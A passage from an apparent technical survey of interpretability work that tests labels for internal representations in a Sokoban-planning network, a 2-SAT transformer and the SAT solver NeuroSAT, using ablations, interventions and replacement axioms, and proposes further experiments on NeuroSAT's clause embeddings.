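They tested the names with an ablation. Before each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board, so that the channel could no longer carry information from one step to the next. Ablating all 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The difference therefore comes mostly from the kind of channel.

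Ablation shows that the path channels carry something the network needs over time, but not that "a box will move left from here" is the right description. The researchers therefore also edited the channels according to their names for 10,000 moves, to make the network choose a different move from the one it was about to make.

| What the researchers edited | Network took the intended move |
|---|---|
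| Channels that hold the next move for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction from a probe | 82.5% |
| Player direction from a probe | 20.7% |

The top row is the least informative because those channels feed almost directly into the network's choice of move. The player channels score lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push a box.

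Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely vary along with the path channels. Intervening on the path channels worked much better than using the probe for the player's moves, but only slightly better for boxes (86.3% against 82.5%, each with a margin of more than 2 points). Success rates also depend heavily on the test. Bush and colleagues steered the player's route with a probe more than 90% of the time, in levels they had designed for the purpose.

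### How the network builds a route

Because each path channel stands for one direction, the researchers could read the weights between channels as rules for extending a route:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate a few path squares next to each of them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weights for turning pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, but more weakly, so routes go straight until something blocks them.
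3. Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route, which erases the blocked piece and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each inhibits the other, and the stronger one remains.

Several interventions tested these steps. To test the third, Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a planned move suddenly lost more than half its activity next to a square with a negative value. When they made that value positive, the planned move no longer weakened in 85% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 49% for channels that hold nearer moves. They point out that negative values in the nearer-move channels also come from competition between directions.

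Another experiment showed that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because shorter routes join up sooner, not because it compares their lengths. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its path channels, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The label "route length" would therefore fit the network's ordinary behaviour but misdescribe what it computes.

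The rules also predicted how to repair a failure. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones the activity fades before the two ends of a long route meet. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had failed above 15 by 15. For a 40-by-40 level, the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solves it, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

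Four more networks with different random starts developed the same types of channel and connection, but all the interventions above come from one network. The researchers could not name 21 of the 96 channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### A transformer for 2-SAT

In 2-SAT, every clause has two literals, so if one literal in a clause such as (x or y) is false, the other must be true. A program can follow these chains of forced values and quickly check whether they lead to a contradiction, which makes 2-SAT much easier than 3-SAT.

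Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a small transformer on a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, keeping 40% of them for testing. Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, and the network reads it as a line of text and answers whether it is satisfiable. It was right on 99.76% of the test formulas. From its internals, the researchers worked out the following procedure:

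1. The first of its two blocks gathers each clause into one embedding, at the position of the clause's second literal.
2. The second block tries out assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and 34 of the block's 512 hidden units respond to whether particular ones satisfy the formula. Most of these units cover several assignments.
3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is strongly active.

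The network therefore learned to check every possible assignment instead of following chains. This is practical with 32 assignments but impractical with many variables.

To decide whether such a description is valid, Palumbo and colleagues proposed four axioms. They treat the description as a program that runs in steps alongside the network. One translation turns an embedding into the program's terms, such as a list of clauses. Another turns those terms back into an embedding. The axioms then require that, on nearly all inputs:

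- after each step, the program's state matches the state translated from the network, when the program has run by itself from the beginning
- the same holds when the program does only the latest step and takes its starting point from the network
- the network's final answer stays the same when the program does all the work up to some point, and the network finishes from the translated result
- the answer stays the same when the program replaces just one step

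The axioms about whole runs are necessary because errors can add up. Three steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on as many as 15%. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of formulas on which the description failed. The researchers tried two descriptions of the 34 units. In the simple one, each unit responds if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that a satisfying assignment makes a unit less active.

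| Step | State does not match | Answer changes when the program replaces the step |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Units, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Units, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The clause labels match perfectly on the test set if (x or y) counts as the same clause as (y or x). If the order has to match, the failure rate rises to 85%. Replacing the clause embeddings with standard ones, built only from the labels, still changes 4.2% of the answers, although the network is wrong on only 0.24% of formulas. Something outside the labels therefore affects its answers. It may be in the clause embeddings or at the final position, where the researchers used an average.

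The simple lists describe the units' behaviour much worse but work better as a replacement. This is probably because a program that correctly checks all 32 assignments gives the right answer whatever the real units do. It would then disagree with the network only when the network is wrong, and 0.29% is close to the network's own error rate. A correct algorithm can therefore do well on a replacement test even if the network uses a somewhat different one, and only comparing internal states reveals the difference.

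The replacement also needed amplified activations, so the researchers set each responding unit to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting a unit as active. Without this amplification, 13.5% of the answers changed with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but say they may not be sufficient.

### Labels without such a test

Researchers have not run a comparable test on any label taken from PC1 and PC2 alone, including NeuroSAT's five. Nobody has altered a colouring network's embeddings to change a vertex's support, or a clique network's embeddings to change a vertex's degree rank. The routing autoencoder's boundary, cluster and separator features are also untested. Zhang and colleagues ablated LEHD's dimensions 31 and 97 but did not test whether the dimensions' names are accurate.

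Shoham and colleagues' experiment with an inserted clause is no substitute for intervening on the embeddings, because adding a clause changes the input. Every embedding can then change for many reasons, and the network's response shows only that the new clause affects the network. Shoham and colleagues mention a criterion from image classification, by which a concept is important if removing it from the pictures makes the classifier worse. That test doesn't work for support, which depends on the current assignment. The assignment isn't part of the formula, so a researcher can remove support only by changing the embeddings.

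### An intervention on support

Making a high-support variable in NeuroSAT flip by pushing its two literal embeddings towards zero on PC1, where variables with support 0 lie, would be weak evidence that the solver uses support. The sign of PC1 is the variable's value, so the push brings the variable closer to flipping whatever the distance from zero represents.

A better intervention would change the clause embeddings, one step earlier. If the label is right, these embeddings mark the clauses that have exactly one true literal, and each literal sums the marks. Suppose x supports three clauses. Researchers could replace the embedding of one of them with that of a clause from the same formula and round that has two true literals. The messages to x would then indicate that it supports only two clauses. Its distance from zero on PC1 should shrink with each clause replaced.

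This test would distinguish support from the number of clauses a variable makes true, which the earlier measurements could not do. A clause is true whether it has one true literal or two, so if PC1 followed that number, the replacement should make no difference. The test would not distinguish support from the slope of a relaxed MaxSAT objective, because the two are equal once a formula is solved.

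NeuroSAT recomputes each clause embedding in every round, so the effect of a single replacement would probably fade. The researchers would also have to replace the clause's memory and repeat the change for several rounds, as Bush and colleagues did on the short routes. They would need two controls. In one, the donor clause would also have exactly one true literal, so the patch should have no effect. In the other, they would move the clause embedding by the same distance in several random directions.

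Researchers could next test whether NeuroSAT acts on the altered count. At density 4.1, some runs still have a few false clauses after round 30. In these runs, researchers could pick variables that appear in a false clause and have support of 3 or more, then hide that support by patching every clause they support. If NeuroSAT uses support to choose what to flip, these variables should begin to flip about as often as variables that appear in a false clause and really have support of 0. The flips would break true clauses, so fewer runs should end in a solution. A formula with 1,500 variables and ten false clauses would offer about nine such variables, and a few hundred formulas would be enough for a reliable comparison. To avoid relying on PC1, researchers could read the assignment with Selsam and colleagues' clustering method and record whether the literals' votes still switch to "satisfiable".

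A replacement test like Palumbo and colleagues' would examine all the labels at once. Researchers would stop NeuroSAT at round 30 and group the literals by truth value, support and appearance count. They would replace each literal's embedding and memory with its group's average, do the same for clauses grouped by number of true literals, and let the run continue. If the network still solved as many formulas, the labels would capture nearly everything it needs from that point on. If it solved far fewer, researchers would need to find out what the averages had removed. Replacing the states at round 5 or 10 would test the labels early in the run, which none of them yet explains.
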